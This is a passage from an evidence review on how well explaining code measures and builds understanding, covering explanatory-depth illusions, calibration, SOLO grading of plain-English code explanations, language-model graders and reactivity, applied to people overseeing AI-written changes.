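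However, hiding the source too early can do harm. Hiller and colleagues (2020), in *Example-Based Learning*, gave learners basic principles and then examples, and prompted them to explain how the two were connected. Among learners who had not been prompted to work through the principles first, those who had to explain without seeing them did worse, both immediately and a week later. Among those who had worked through them, hiding the principles neither helped nor harmed performance after a week.

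An overseer who will maintain the page should therefore work out her explanation with the code open before approving the change, and explain it again from memory at least a day later. She should then reopen the code, because recall does not help her relearn the parts she has forgotten.

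## Does explaining make people better judges of their own understanding?

Explaining often makes people better judges of their own understanding. Explaining how something works tends to make people less sure that they understand it, which usually makes their judgment more accurate because most people start out overconfident. Explaining can also help people tell which parts they understand and which they don't, but this second effect depends much more on when and how they explain.

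An overseer could benefit from either effect even if she learned nothing new about the code. If she realises while explaining the shop page that she can't say what happens after the bank refuses a card, she can find out before she approves the change. The stronger physics students in the 1989 study noticed gaps in their own understanding far more often than the weaker ones.

### Overconfidence and relative accuracy

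Calibration is how closely a person's judgement of their own understanding matches their test performance. There are two ways to measure it, and an activity can improve calibration on one measure without improving it on the other.

Overconfidence is a person's average judgement minus their average score. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text on a complex topic* (2025) uses the term for "confidence judgments that exceed performance", and "underconfidence" for the opposite. Relative accuracy is how well a person can tell which parts they understand better than others.

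Suppose Ana and Ben both read four changes that an AI has made to the shop's website. For each change, they predict how many of ten questions about it they will answer correctly. They then take the test and happen to get the same scores:

| Change | Score (both) | Ana's prediction | Ben's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment page | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Refund form | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Search box | 4 | 8 | 6 |
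| Login page | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| **Average** | **5** | **8.5** | **5** |

Ana is overconfident by 3.5 questions. Ben's overconfidence is zero, but he is surest about the login page, which he understands least.

Researchers often measure relative accuracy with a correlation called gamma. They take every pair of changes and count the pairs that the person's predictions put in the right order ($C$) and in the wrong order ($D$):

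$$\gamma = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Four changes make six pairs. Ana orders all six correctly, so her gamma is 1. Ben orders only one pair correctly, the payment page and the refund form, so his gamma is $(1 - 5)/6 = -0.67$.

If Ana and Ben each had an hour to reread the code, Ana would start with the login page, which she most needs to reread, while Ben would start with the refund form and the payment page. Making Ana less confident about everything would correct her overconfidence, but it wouldn't help Ben, whose confidence is already right on average.

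### The illusion of explanatory depth

The best-known evidence that explaining lowers confidence comes from Rozenblit and Keil (2002). *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure they used. People first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also answered a question about each of the four and read an expert's explanation of it.

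People rated their understanding lower after explaining than before. They had thought they understood how things work in more depth than they did, which Rozenblit and Keil called the illusion of explanatory depth. Other researchers later used data from two of the studies to calculate an effect size of 0.49 for the drop.

The illusion was much stronger for mechanisms than for other kinds of knowledge. *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* (Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, 2011) reports that Rozenblit and Keil found no drop in self-ratings for procedures, such as cooking pasta, and a much smaller drop for facts and for stories, such as film plots. This suggests that the illusion is not just general overconfidence, which would have affected all these kinds of knowledge.

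One reason may be that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker who asks, "How does this work?" They want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio waves carry music. If people interpret a question about their understanding the same way, they may rate their understanding of zippers highly because they can use one, then lower the rating after trying to explain how the teeth lock.

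Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students, using a zipper and a hand-operated air pump. Some students first rated their general understanding, as in the original studies, while others rated how well they understood the physical workings. The second group's ratings dropped much less after explaining the devices (a difference of $d = 0.60$), and for the pump the illusion disappeared. Much of the illusion therefore seems to come from a vague first question. A colleague who asks an overseer "Do you know how the page tells an approval from a refusal?" may get a more accurate answer than one who asks "Do you understand this change?", even without asking for an explanation.

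Researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in children and adults, and for natural and social processes as well as devices. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people. Power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on this illusion.

Expertise doesn't remove the illusion either. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics or object-oriented programming, but not everyday topics such as WiFi. A programmer may therefore be most prone to the illusion when overseeing code. People also seem to mistake having access to an explanation for knowing it, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that easy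 answers from AI will make this worse.

### Doubts that spread

The usual account of the illusion is that trying to explain a zipper exposes gaps in a person's knowledge of zippers. If so, explaining a zipper shouldn't change how well they think they understand snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, tested this in three online experiments. People rated their understanding of six things, explained one of them, and then rated all six again.

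The first experiment, with 240 people, had no comparison group. In the other two, which had 327 and 264 people, some participants copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The second experiment used only devices, and the third also included snow, earthquakes, immigration and trade with China. Ratings fell by these amounts on the seven-point scale:

| What people rated | Second experiment | Third experiment |
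|---|---|---|
| The thing they had explained | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Things they had not explained | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| All six things, after only copying a text | 0.19 | 0.15 |

People who explained one item also became less confident that they understood the others. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining a different item works better than explaining the item itself, because the pattern varied from item to item. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people lower their ratings only because they have found a particular gap in their knowledge. Failing to explain a zipper may instead make people feel less knowledgeable in general.

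Part of the drop in ratings has nothing to do with explaining. In the second experiment, people who only copied a text lowered their ratings about half as much as those who explained. Perhaps they thought harder the second time, or took being asked again as a sign that their first rating was too high. In the third experiment, ratings of the explained topic fell only slightly more than ratings after copying. More people also seem to have dropped out when they had to explain, which could have left a more reflective group. However, the effects were smaller in the experiment where more people dropped out.

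These experiments measured changes in confidence but did not compare the ratings with a test score. A general loss of confidence improves calibration for people who start out overconfident but worsens it for people whose first rating was right. If Ana lowers all her predictions by the same amount, she still ranks the four changes in the same order, so her relative accuracy doesn't improve.

Admitting ignorance also doesn't necessarily change what people decide. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) are often cited for finding that people take more moderate political positions after explaining how a policy would work. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) tried to replicate this in three studies. As in the 2013 work, people said they understood the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions were no less extreme. An overseer could likewise admit that she doesn't quite understand how the page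 handles refusals and still approve it.

### Knowing which text one has understood

To study relative accuracy, researchers have people read several texts, predict how well they will do on a test of each, and then take the tests. The predictions usually correlate only weakly with the scores. *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval* gives typical average gamma correlations of 0.25 to 0.27. At 0.26, a reader puts a pair of texts in the right order about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) calls learners "strikingly poor" at monitoring their comprehension.

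Able learners aren't necessarily better judges of what they have learned. *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, which pooled data from 2,406 people, found that better learners judged their own learning slightly less accurately. In particular, they often remembered things they had expected to forget.

People can't inspect their own understanding directly, so they judge it by cues such as how familiar the subject is, how easily they read the text or how many details they remember. These cues are weak signs of whether they could use the text to work something out. *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention* notes that people judge more accurately when they rely on their ability to explain the text than when they rely on their familiarity with the subject. Trying to explain the text gives them evidence of that ability.

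Timing matters, however. Keith Thiede and colleagues had students read several texts and either summarize each one or list a few keywords that captured its main point. Students who did this after reading all the texts judged their comprehension more accurately than those who did it immediately after each text or not at all. The delay helped only when students had to produce something from memory. Waiting alone, thinking about the text, or reading keywords that someone else had chosen didn't help.

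The likely reason is that people forget the wording of a text much faster than the mental model they built from it. Right after reading, a student can write a decent summary from the wording alone, so writing it feels easy whether or not she understood the text. Later, she has to rely on her mental model, and she will struggle if she never built one. Anderson and Thiede (2008) found that students who wrote summaries immediately often based their predictions on how well they could reproduce details, while those who waited often based theirs on how well they could describe the main ideas.

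A meta-analysis combined 26 comparisons that tested activities meant to draw attention to deeper understanding, such as delayed summaries and keywords, and concept maps. The average correlation between people's predictions and their scores was 0.14 without these activities and 0.41 with them. If these correlations were all gammas, people would correctly predict which of two texts they would score higher on about 57 percent of the time without the activities and 70 percent with them. The effect size was 0.46, with a confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.60, and it fell only to 0.41 after a correction for possible unpublished studies.

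That is a real improvement, but people still get about three pairs in ten wrong. The gains are smaller when people judge their own solutions to problems, which may be closer to what an overseer does. Janssen and Lazonder (2024) pooled 35 studies of problem-solving tasks and found an average effect of 0.25.

### Explaining while reading

Self-explanation should help people judge their understanding without a delay, because people who explain a text as they read have to build a mental model of it and can notice when they can't. Griffin, Wiley and Thiede (2008) found that students who explained texts to themselves while rereading judged their comprehension more accurately than students who only reread. The benefit didn't depend on the students' reading ability or working memory capacity.

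Later results have been less consistent. The meta-analysis included only two studies of self-explanation without rereading. One found that it improved relative accuracy, and the other, by Jaeger and Wiley (2014), found no benefit and a slight tendency toward lower accuracy. The two studies used similar students, texts and procedures, so it isn't clear why they disagreed. The average effect of self-explanation could easily have been zero. Every other activity in the meta-analysis had a positive average effect, though the effect for concept maps fell just short of statistical significance.

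Jaeger and Wiley's students may have had too much to do at once. When they reported what they had based their judgements on, those who explained were, if anything, less likely than the others to mention signs of deeper understanding. Students' judgements improved in both studies that had them explain during a second reading. An overseer who reads a change once to find out what it does, then explains it on a second reading, may have more attention to spare for what she can't explain.

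What people expect a test to ask also matters. The activity with the largest average effect was telling readers that the questions would require inference and showing them examples. Readers who don't know this tend to judge whether they will remember the text. An overseer may feel ready to explain what the page does, but expecting a colleague to ask what could go wrong gives her reason to check whether she knows.

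### When a fluent explanation misleads

If people judge their understanding by how easily they can explain something, they will be misled when they can do so without understanding it. An overseer who has just read the AI's summary can easily say that the page "waits until the bank has replied", and she may take that ease as a sign that she understands the change. The students who wrote immediate summaries were misled in the same way by how much they could reproduce.

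Learners also tend to think they have learned little when a task feels hard, although the effort often means they are learning. An overseer who struggles to work out what happens after a dropped connection may therefore end up less confident than a colleague who never considered the problem.

Explaining also did not improve people's judgements in problem-solving experiments. Learners who explained the steps of a solution to themselves did not become more accurate at judging their own performance, but learners who produced all or part of a solution did. The researchers suspected that explaining was too demanding, so learners produced poor explanations, which were then a poor guide to what they knew.

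Receiving an explanation carries a similar risk. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that viewers of explainer videos are especially likely to overestimate their understanding, partly because they assume that if they can follow what happens, they know why it happens. *Confidence and knowledge calibrations after reading an introductory text on a complex topic* raises the same concern about introductory texts that oversimplify. Someone who repeats such an explanation may well become more confident in it without noticing what it left out.

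There is less direct evidence that producing an explanation makes people more confident without improving their understanding. The experiments on texts show that people often rely on misleading signs of understanding, and that explaining doesn't always stop them, but few show that explaining raised confidence. In the experiments on devices, confidence usually fell after people tried to explain. However, those participants had to explain devices such as zippers from what they already knew, without a summary to repeat. An overseer usually has a summary, so explaining could well make her more confident.

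### Informative even when it teaches nothing

Explaining can help people judge their own understanding more accurately without teaching them anything about the subject. In two experiments by Fukaya (2013), university students read texts, including some about everyday devices. Some students read without expecting to explain, others expected to explain but never did, and a third group explained the texts aloud. Those who explained judged their comprehension more accurately, but merely expecting to explain did not help. Lachner and colleagues report that the groups' scores on the comprehension tests did not differ significantly in either experiment.

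The pooled results for delayed summaries, keywords and diagrams show the same pattern. Among university students, these tasks improved relative accuracy by 0.62 but had an effect of $-0.05$ on comprehension, with a margin of error from $-0.24$ to 0.14. Among schoolchildren, the effects were 0.31 on accuracy and $-0.03$ on comprehension. A small gain in comprehension is possible, but would be much smaller than the gain in accuracy.

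Better judgement is useful only if people can act on it. In another experiment, students studied how combustion engines work and explained the material on video, either between two study periods or after both. Those who explained between the periods remembered more, and their better monitoring of their own comprehension statistically accounted for the difference. They did no better on transfer questions, so they may have used the second period mostly to pick up facts they had missed.

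Fukaya's result also limits what a manager can expect from warning overseers that they may have to explain a change. The warning may help them learn, but if expecting to explain doesn't make them better judges of their own understanding, they will be no better at recognizing what they have missed in changes they aren't asked to explain.

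## How well does an explanation measure what its author understands?

An explanation is a moderately good measure of understanding. It separates stronger groups from weaker ones fairly well, but it is often wrong about an individual. Someone who doesn't understand the material may explain it well (a false pass), and someone who does understand it may explain it poorly (a false failure).

If a colleague wrongly passes an overseer, a faulty payment page may go live without anyone having understood it, whereas if he wrongly fails her, she only loses some time rereading code she already understands.

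### What a pass is worth

Suppose 100 reviewers each explain a change once, and 60 of them understand it. Of those who understand it, 85 percent pass. Of those who don't, 35 percent pass anyway. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the change | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Don't understand it | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| **Total** | **65** | **35** | **100** |

Of the 65 who pass, 51 understand the change:

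$$P(\text{understands} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.85}{0.60 \times 0.85 + 0.40 \times 0.35} = \frac{0.51}{0.65} \approx 0.78$$

The chance that an author understands the change is therefore 78 percent after a pass and 26 percent after a failure, because 9 of the 35 who fail do understand it. Without an explanation, the colleague's best estimate would have been 60 percent for everyone.

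These chances depend on how many people understood the change. If only 30 of the 100 did, and the same share of each group passed, a pass would mean a 51 percent chance of understanding. The check is then least reliable for changes that few people understand, which are the ones where a manager needs it most.

A stricter grader would pass fewer people who don't understand the change but fail more who do. Suppose 70 percent of those who understand it now pass, along with 10 percent of those who don't. If 60 out of 100 people understand it, someone who passes has a 91 percent chance of understanding it, but 18 people who understand it fail, twice as many as before.

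The pass rate can also mislead a manager who wants to know how many overseers understand what they approve. In the first example, the pass rate is 65 percent, close to the 60 percent who understand, but only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. If only 30 percent understood, the pass rate would still be 50 percent. These figures assume a single attempt and would change if people could try again.

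### The SOLO scale

To judge an explanation, a grader needs some idea of what a good one looks like. Many researchers use the SOLO scale (Structure of the Observed Learning Outcome), which the educational psychologists John Biggs and Kevin Collis devised for schoolwork of all kinds. It sorts answers by how far they connect the facts they mention. Here is an answer about the shop page at each level:

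| Level | What the answer contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prestructural | Something irrelevant, or a basic misunderstanding | "It makes the page load faster." |
| Unistructural | One correct point | "It changes when the 'order placed' message appears." |
| Multistructural | Several correct points, unconnected | "The customer clicks 'pay'. The page contacts the bank. It waits for an answer. Then it shows the message." |
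| Relational | The points joined into a cause or purpose | "It waits so that a customer whose card the bank refuses doesn't think the order went through." |
| Extended abstract | The same idea carried beyond the case | "No page should announce something before it has happened, so we should check the refund form too." |

*Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (Lister, Simon and colleagues, 2006) was the first paper to apply the scale to reading code. It points out that an answer's level is separate from its correctness. For example, the relational answer in the table is false if the AI's code waits for the bank's reply without checking what it was. An overseer could give that answer after reading only the title of the change, because the answer describes the change's purpose. A grader who hadn't read the code either would give her high marks.

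### Explaining code in plain English

The best direct evidence comes from programming courses. Teachers show students a few lines of code and ask them to explain in plain English what the code does. The same students usually also trace code, which means working out by hand what it will produce, and write some of their own. Researchers can then compare their marks on all three tasks.

Lister and colleagues asked students to explain a piece of code in the final exam of a first programming course. The code checked whether a list of numbers was in order. Of 108 students, a third gave this purpose, and half described what the code did without mentioning its purpose, often line by line. Seven of eight teachers gave the purpose. About half of the students who did better on the exam's multiple-choice questions gave it too, while the rest mostly left it out.

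Some students may have known the code's purpose but thought the examiners wanted every line explained. To test this, Sheard, Carbone and colleagues (2008), in *Going SOLO to assess novice programmers*, gave 120 students a clearer instruction. Many still answered at the multistructural level, so the wording of the question can't have been the only reason. But the wording does matter. Chen, Azad and colleagues (2020), in *A Validated Scoring Rubric for Explain-in-Plain-English Questions*, found that students tended to write long, detailed answers until they had seen samples of what the graders wanted.

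Chen and colleagues compared the explanations of 452 students with their other exam answers. The correlation between scores for explaining code and scores for writing it was 0.555. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the better explainer of two students picked at random is also the better writer of code about 69 percent of the time.

Venables, Tan and Lister (2009), in *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*, found a stronger relation among 32 students. Marks for explaining code accounted for 49 percent of the variation in marks for writing code, a correlation of 0.70. Marks for tracing accounted for 50 percent, and the two together for 66 percent. Tracing and explaining were less closely related, with marks for one accounting for 26 percent of the variation in marks for the other.

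Explaining two short pieces of code was nearly as good a guide to a student's writing as a different kind of writing task. Two similar writing tasks in the same exam shared 80 percent of their variation, but those two and a third, different task shared only 54 percent, which is close to the 49 percent shared by explaining and writing.

The two explanations also work as a pass-or-fail test of whether a student can write code that repeats a step. Of the 12 students who explained both pieces correctly, 10 (83 percent) did well on the two tasks that required writing such code. Of the other 20 students, 3 (15 percent) did well. The test did somewhat better than the one in the invented example, but with 32 students the true figures could be quite different.

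The result also depended on the question. Marks for explaining code that swaps two values accounted for 39 percent of the variation in writing, while marks for explaining code that prints the largest of three numbers accounted for 28 percent. Students could get full marks only by stating the code's purpose. Among those who didn't get full marks, explanation marks accounted for just 6 percent of the variation in writing. Leaving out the best students would lower this figure anyway, but the figure suggests that graders learn little from ranking the weaker answers.

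### What the correlations leave open

As with the physics students in the 1989 study, these correlations don't show that explaining improves the other skills. They also don't show which skill people have to learn first. *Reevaluating the relationship between explaining, tracing, and writing skills in CS1* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2022) tried to settle the order by using four exams and more than 600 students to compare 458 ways in which explaining, tracing, writing and putting lines of code in order might depend on one another. Across the exams, 29 of these tied for the best fit, and no two exams had the same best fits. The skills were so closely related that exam marks alone could not show which came first.

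The studies compare how well students explain one piece of code with how well they write another. They show that people who explain well tend to be better programmers, but not whether someone who explains a piece of code well has understood that code. This gap matters more for an explain-back check, because a colleague may already know that the overseer is a good programmer and want to know whether she has understood a particular change. An expert who has only skimmed the change may still explain it plausibly, while a beginner who has studied it for an hour may explain it badly.

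The students were also nearly all beginners, and their abilities varied widely. Among professionals of similar skill, the correlations would probably be smaller.

### Passing without understanding

The simplest way to pass an explain-back check without understanding the code is to paraphrase it. In one method of automatic grading, a language model writes code from the student's explanation, and tests check whether that code does the same as the original. Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025), in *Counting the Trees in the Forest*, note that this method accepts a correct line-by-line description as readily as a statement of purpose. This is unsurprising, since a line-by-line description is almost a set of instructions for writing the code. Such an answer can be complete and accurate but still only knowledge-telling.

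Requiring a purpose prevents that, but the overseer may have borrowed the purpose too. If the AI's summary says that the page waits so that customers with refused cards aren't misled, she can give a relational answer by changing a few words. She could also ask the AI to write the whole explanation. Even the best grader can't reliably detect this from the text, because the text may be excellent.

Dillon, Hasan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering Comprehension in Introductory Programming through Code Reviews and Verbal Explanations* that spoken explanations show what students understand more reliably than written ones. They let 32 students use ChatGPT for programming assignments and had them explain their code in writing and aloud. Most did well at both. But the researchers assumed that speech is more reliable and didn't test it, and the students submitted recordings, so they could have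 read from a script. The argument is more convincing for a live conversation, where a colleague can ask questions the speaker hasn't prepared for.

Fluent speech can also mislead graders, since technical terms can sound like expertise. Graders also have to decide how to score vague answers. Chen and colleagues had a separate score for explanations that were neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. A colleague who can only choose "pass" or "fail" has to guess what the person meant, and will probably guess generously if he likes her or is in a hurry to finish.

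### Failing despite understanding

Poor wording can hide good understanding. On Chen and colleagues' scale from 0 to 6, a 5 means the student stated the key ideas in faulty English. A 4 means the wording allows a wrong reading, although the student probably understood. For example, a student explaining code that subtracted a number from every item in a list wrote that the result "is stored in previous position". The graders thought the student meant that each result replaced the original item, but the phrase could also mean that it went one place earlier in the list.

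In three of the four groups of students, about 5 percent of answers received a 4. If only a 6 counted as a pass, the students who gave those answers would all fail, even though most of them probably understood the material.

People working in a second language are especially likely to fail in this way. About a quarter of the students in the study by Lister and colleagues were not native speakers of English, which makes it harder to tell from their answers what they understood. Code-generation grading may help because it can work in several languages, so people can explain in the one they know best.

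Spelling errors can also lower a score. Earlier studies found that human raters gave quite different scores to texts with and without such errors. *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026) found that the scores from a system based on a language model hardly changed until more than 30 percent of the characters were wrong, so a machine may grade people who write badly more fairly than a human would.

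Some people may also have skills that they can't put into words. *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (2021) reports that students had difficulty explaining code they had written. That alone doesn't show that they understood more than they could explain, because a student can get a program to work by trial and error.

Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent (1984) produced the classic evidence that people can have a skill they can't explain. They had people run a simulated sugar factory, choosing the size of the workforce each round to keep output at a target. With practice, people got better at hitting the target but no better at answering written questions about how the factory worked. Instruction improved their answers but not their control of the factory. A test of explanation would therefore have been a poor measure of how well people could run the factory.

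Later researchers doubted that the skilled players knew so much more than they could say. Stanley and colleagues (1989) found that people's own performance improved first, but after longer practice they could also give instructions that helped newcomers. Dienes and Fahey (1995) found signs that players remembered what had worked in particular situations, so questions about general rules would not have revealed what they knew. Shanks and St. John (1994) objected more broadly that a test of verbal knowledge must cover the information people actually use.

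The factory results therefore show, in part, the risk of asking the wrong question. They also concern a skill that people build over many rounds with immediate feedback. An overseer who reads a change once has had no such practice with it, so poor wording probably causes more of her false failures than unspoken skill does.

### Do human graders agree?

Trained graders agree fairly well about short explanations. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Smith and colleagues had two researchers classify students' explanations as incorrect, line-by-line or relational. On the two questions that both researchers graded, kappa was 0.80 and 0.83.

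Chen and colleagues had more trouble getting graders to agree. They first tried a four-level version of SOLO and found it too unreliable, because answers varied in correctness and ambiguity as well as in structure. With their seven-point scale, the median alpha over 52 questions was 0.775, just below the usual standard of 0.8, and 15 of the questions had an alpha below 0.667. On one question, the graders agreed less than chance would predict. The code in that question printed each number on its own line, and when students left out that detail, one grader gave them a 3 and the other a 6.

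Fifteen teachers and teaching assistants who had never seen the scale also ranked answers by how well the students seemed to understand the code. Their order matched the scale's 65 percent of the time when two answers were one point apart, and about 80 percent of the time when they were two points apart. Experienced people therefore tend to agree about large differences but often disagree about small ones, which is a problem for a check with a single pass mark.

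Unlike a busy colleague, these graders had trained on sample answers and had a third person to settle their disagreements. The questions were also about code whose purpose fits into a sentence of 12 words or fewer, and graders would probably disagree more about longer changes. Even when two graders agree, they can be wrong, because both can mistake the same borrowed sentence for understanding.

### Language models as graders

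Language models can now grade some written answers about as consistently as people do, but their performance depends heavily on the task and the instructions. Most studies measure a model by its agreement with human graders, so a model with a perfect score would also repeat the graders' mistakes.

*Evaluating AI models for Autograding Explain in Plain English Questions* (2025) compared several automatic graders on 3,064 plain-English explanations of code. Most of the graders were right 86 to 88 percent of the time. Grading by generating code was slightly more lenient than the other methods.

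Separating line-by-line answers from relational ones is harder. Smith and colleagues had GPT-4o divide each explanation into pieces and match each piece to the code it described. An explanation with many pieces is probably line by line, while one that covers the whole code in a single piece is probably relational. This method agreed with the human labels 81 percent of the time (kappa 0.61). The best current models are much stronger than GPT-4o and might well do better.

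Gai, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *ExplainRoute*, had a model sort learners' explanations of single lines of code into states such as "incorrect", "partial" and "adequate". The model scored 0.238 on a measure of accuracy averaged over the categories, where 1 is perfect. Random guessing among four equally common categories would score about 0.25. The reference labels came from ratings of how closely each explanation resembled an expert's, so an explanation that made a different valid point could have been mislabelled.

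The results are better on whole exams. Habibullah, Alshoibi and Alshiekh (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, tested models on the exams of 570 computing students, each already graded by two people. The best model was off by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two people differed from each other by 2.61. But adding a short instruction to act as a strict grader threw 14 of 17 openly available models off by at least 8 points, and three of them stopped grading. The leading commercial models gave different marks but remained usable. A manager who wants a stricter check should therefore test the exact instruction on answers that people have already graded.

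Language models' marks seem to match human graders' marks most closely when answers need little interpretation. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) covered 1,200 answers and found a correlation of 0.888 between the best model's marks and those of human graders. Agreement was highest on questions that required only exact recall of commands, and a detailed marking scheme helped all the models.

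Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, found a similar pattern in 890 results on schoolchildren's short answers, mostly from older models. The models agreed with human graders less on questions about reading, where the grader has to interpret the meaning of an answer, than on questions about science. Some questions that people graded easily were among the hardest for the models to grade. A manager therefore can't assume that a model will grade an explanation well just because a person would find it easy to judge.

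Models can also grade too leniently. *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) found that most models gave higher marks than teaching assistants did on difficult questions in a bioinformatics course, but not on easy ones. If the same holds for explanations of code, models would wrongly pass some explanations of the changes that are hardest to understand.

Asking several models for a second opinion may not help much, because models can agree with one another without agreeing with a teacher. When *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025) compared 18 models on programming work, most agreed closely with the models' most common marks, but all had limited agreement with the teachers. The teachers may have considered things the models couldn't, such as what a student was trying to do.

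People may also write answers to please the grader. Older scoring programs gave higher marks to students who repeated their text. The system in *Measuring What Matters* generally lowered the score for repetition, ignored meaningless padding and often gave off-topic answers the lowest mark. A newer trick is to ask the grading model for a good mark. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) warns that models trained to follow instructions might comply, whereas a human grader would not. These tricks are probably easier to stop than an overseer copying a sensible explanation from another AI.

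### Predicting, finding errors and repairing

A colleague who wants to know what an overseer understands can ask for something other than an explanation. Each kind of task has its own false passes and false failures:

| Task | Question about the shop page | Passing without understanding | Failing despite understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | "Why does the page wait?" | Repeat the AI's summary | Word the answer badly |
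| Predict | "What appears if the bank refuses the card?" | Guess, or try it out | Slip up in a long chain of steps |
| Find the error | "Refused customers still see 'order placed'. Where is the fault?" | Recognise a familiar fault | Overlook a small detail |
| Repair | "Now fix it." | Try changes until one works | Lack the skill to write code |

Prediction can reveal mistakes that a good explanation hides. Lister and colleagues describe code that is supposed to count the numbers two lists have in common. It starts at the end of each list and stops just before it reaches the first item, so it finds only two of the three shared numbers. They asked eight teachers to think aloud while predicting the result. Five worked out what the code was for, but two of them missed the early stop, even though they could have explained the code's purpose.

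The reverse also happens. In an earlier study, 65 percent of 615 students predicted the correct result for this code. Few of those who had thought aloud showed any sign of knowing what the code was for, because most had stepped through it line by line. Prediction and explanation miss different gaps in understanding. This fits the finding by Venables and colleagues that tracing and explaining together were a better guide to students' ability to write code than either alone.

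Short factual questions may be nearly as informative as explanations, and they are much easier to grade. In *Automatically Generating Questions About Scratch Programs* (2025), students answered questions about programs in Scratch, a language in which users snap blocks together. The number of correct answers correlated 0.467 with the number of features they then programmed. This correlation is slightly lower than the 0.555 for explaining and writing, but the students and tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

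Prediction questions are weak because people can often run the code and read off the answer. Fowler and colleagues mostly avoided this by giving students the output and asking for an input that would produce it. Students do about equally well on such questions whether or not they can run code. For the shop page, the question would be "What could the bank send back that would make the page show 'order placed'?" The right answer is "only an approval" if the code works, and "any reply" if it has the fault. An overseer who has read only the AI's summary would probably say "only an approval" in both cases.

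To find and fix an error, a student must understand both the purpose of the code and its details. Lister and colleagues suggest turning their counting question into such a task by telling students that the code should find three numbers but finds two, and asking them to find, explain and correct the fault. A student who knows only the purpose can't find the fault, and a student who only steps through the code may not see why stopping early is wrong.

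There is less evidence on how well repair measures understanding. Fowler and colleagues cite studies by Yamamoto and others, who concluded that the ability to modify code depends partly on the ability to explain it, but had too few students to test such a complicated model. Repair also takes longer and requires a skill that many overseers don't need. The shop's manager may know exactly why the page has to wait for an approval but be unable to write code, so it would be fairer to ask her to describe what the repaired page should do.

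## Can one check both measure understanding and build it?

One check can do both, but its score then shows how well people understand the material after explaining it. They may have understood it less well before.

The problem is reactivity, which means that measuring something changes it. For example, people who have to record every cigarette may smoke less. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, note that researchers have used reactivity deliberately to reduce smoking and increase exercise. A colleague who wants an explain-back check to build understanding is also using reactivity deliberately. But if he only wants to know what the overseer already understood, reactivity makes the result inaccurate.

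### Thinking aloud and explaining

Psychologists often ask people to talk while they solve problems, so they need to know whether talking changes how people think. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that thinking aloud shouldn't change people's reasoning, because they only say what is already on their minds, though it may slow them down if they have to put a mental image into words. Asking people for reasons can change their thinking, because they must often come up with the reasons first and so consider things they would otherwise have ignored.

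In a later paper, *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998) give the example of multiplying 24 by 36 aloud. A person might say "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "let's see", which would mean little to a listener. To explain the calculation, the person would have to turn these fragments into complete ideas and check that they made sense. Ericsson and Simon think having to explain leads people to choose more orderly methods, because those are easier to describe.

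An overseer who thinks aloud about the shop page might say, "Click, ask the bank, wait, then the message. Fine." If she hasn't thought about refused cards, she won't mention them. If a colleague asks her why the page waits, the question may make her think of them.

Karpf (1973) ran one of the few early experiments that tested thinking aloud properly. Forty people thought aloud while working out which features distinguished pairs of letters, and 20 worked silently. People in both groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50 percent longer.

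*Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) later pooled 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance compared with working silently ($r = -0.03$), but people who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than those who worked silently. Both activities tended to take longer than working silently, so extra time alone probably doesn't account for the benefit of explaining.

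Some results differ from the average. In one experiment reviewed by Double and Birney, older adults who thought aloud during a reasoning test scored the equivalent of 11 IQ points higher, while younger adults did not benefit, and nobody has established why. *Tell Us What You Really Think* (2023) tested 201 people and found that thinking aloud did not disrupt their performance on questions designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer.

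A colleague who wants to know how an overseer normally reviews changes could ask her to think aloud while she reads one. This would probably alter her understanding less than asking for an explanation, but it would also give him a less complete picture of it. Van den Broek (2026), in *Using think-aloud methods to investigate inter- and intra-individual differences in reading processes*, points out that thinking aloud mainly reveals what readers are aware of doing, and warns that frequent interruptions may change how people read.

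### Rating one's own understanding

The colleague could instead ask the overseer to rate her own understanding of the change. This takes a few seconds and doesn't require her to give reasons, but even a rating can be reactive.

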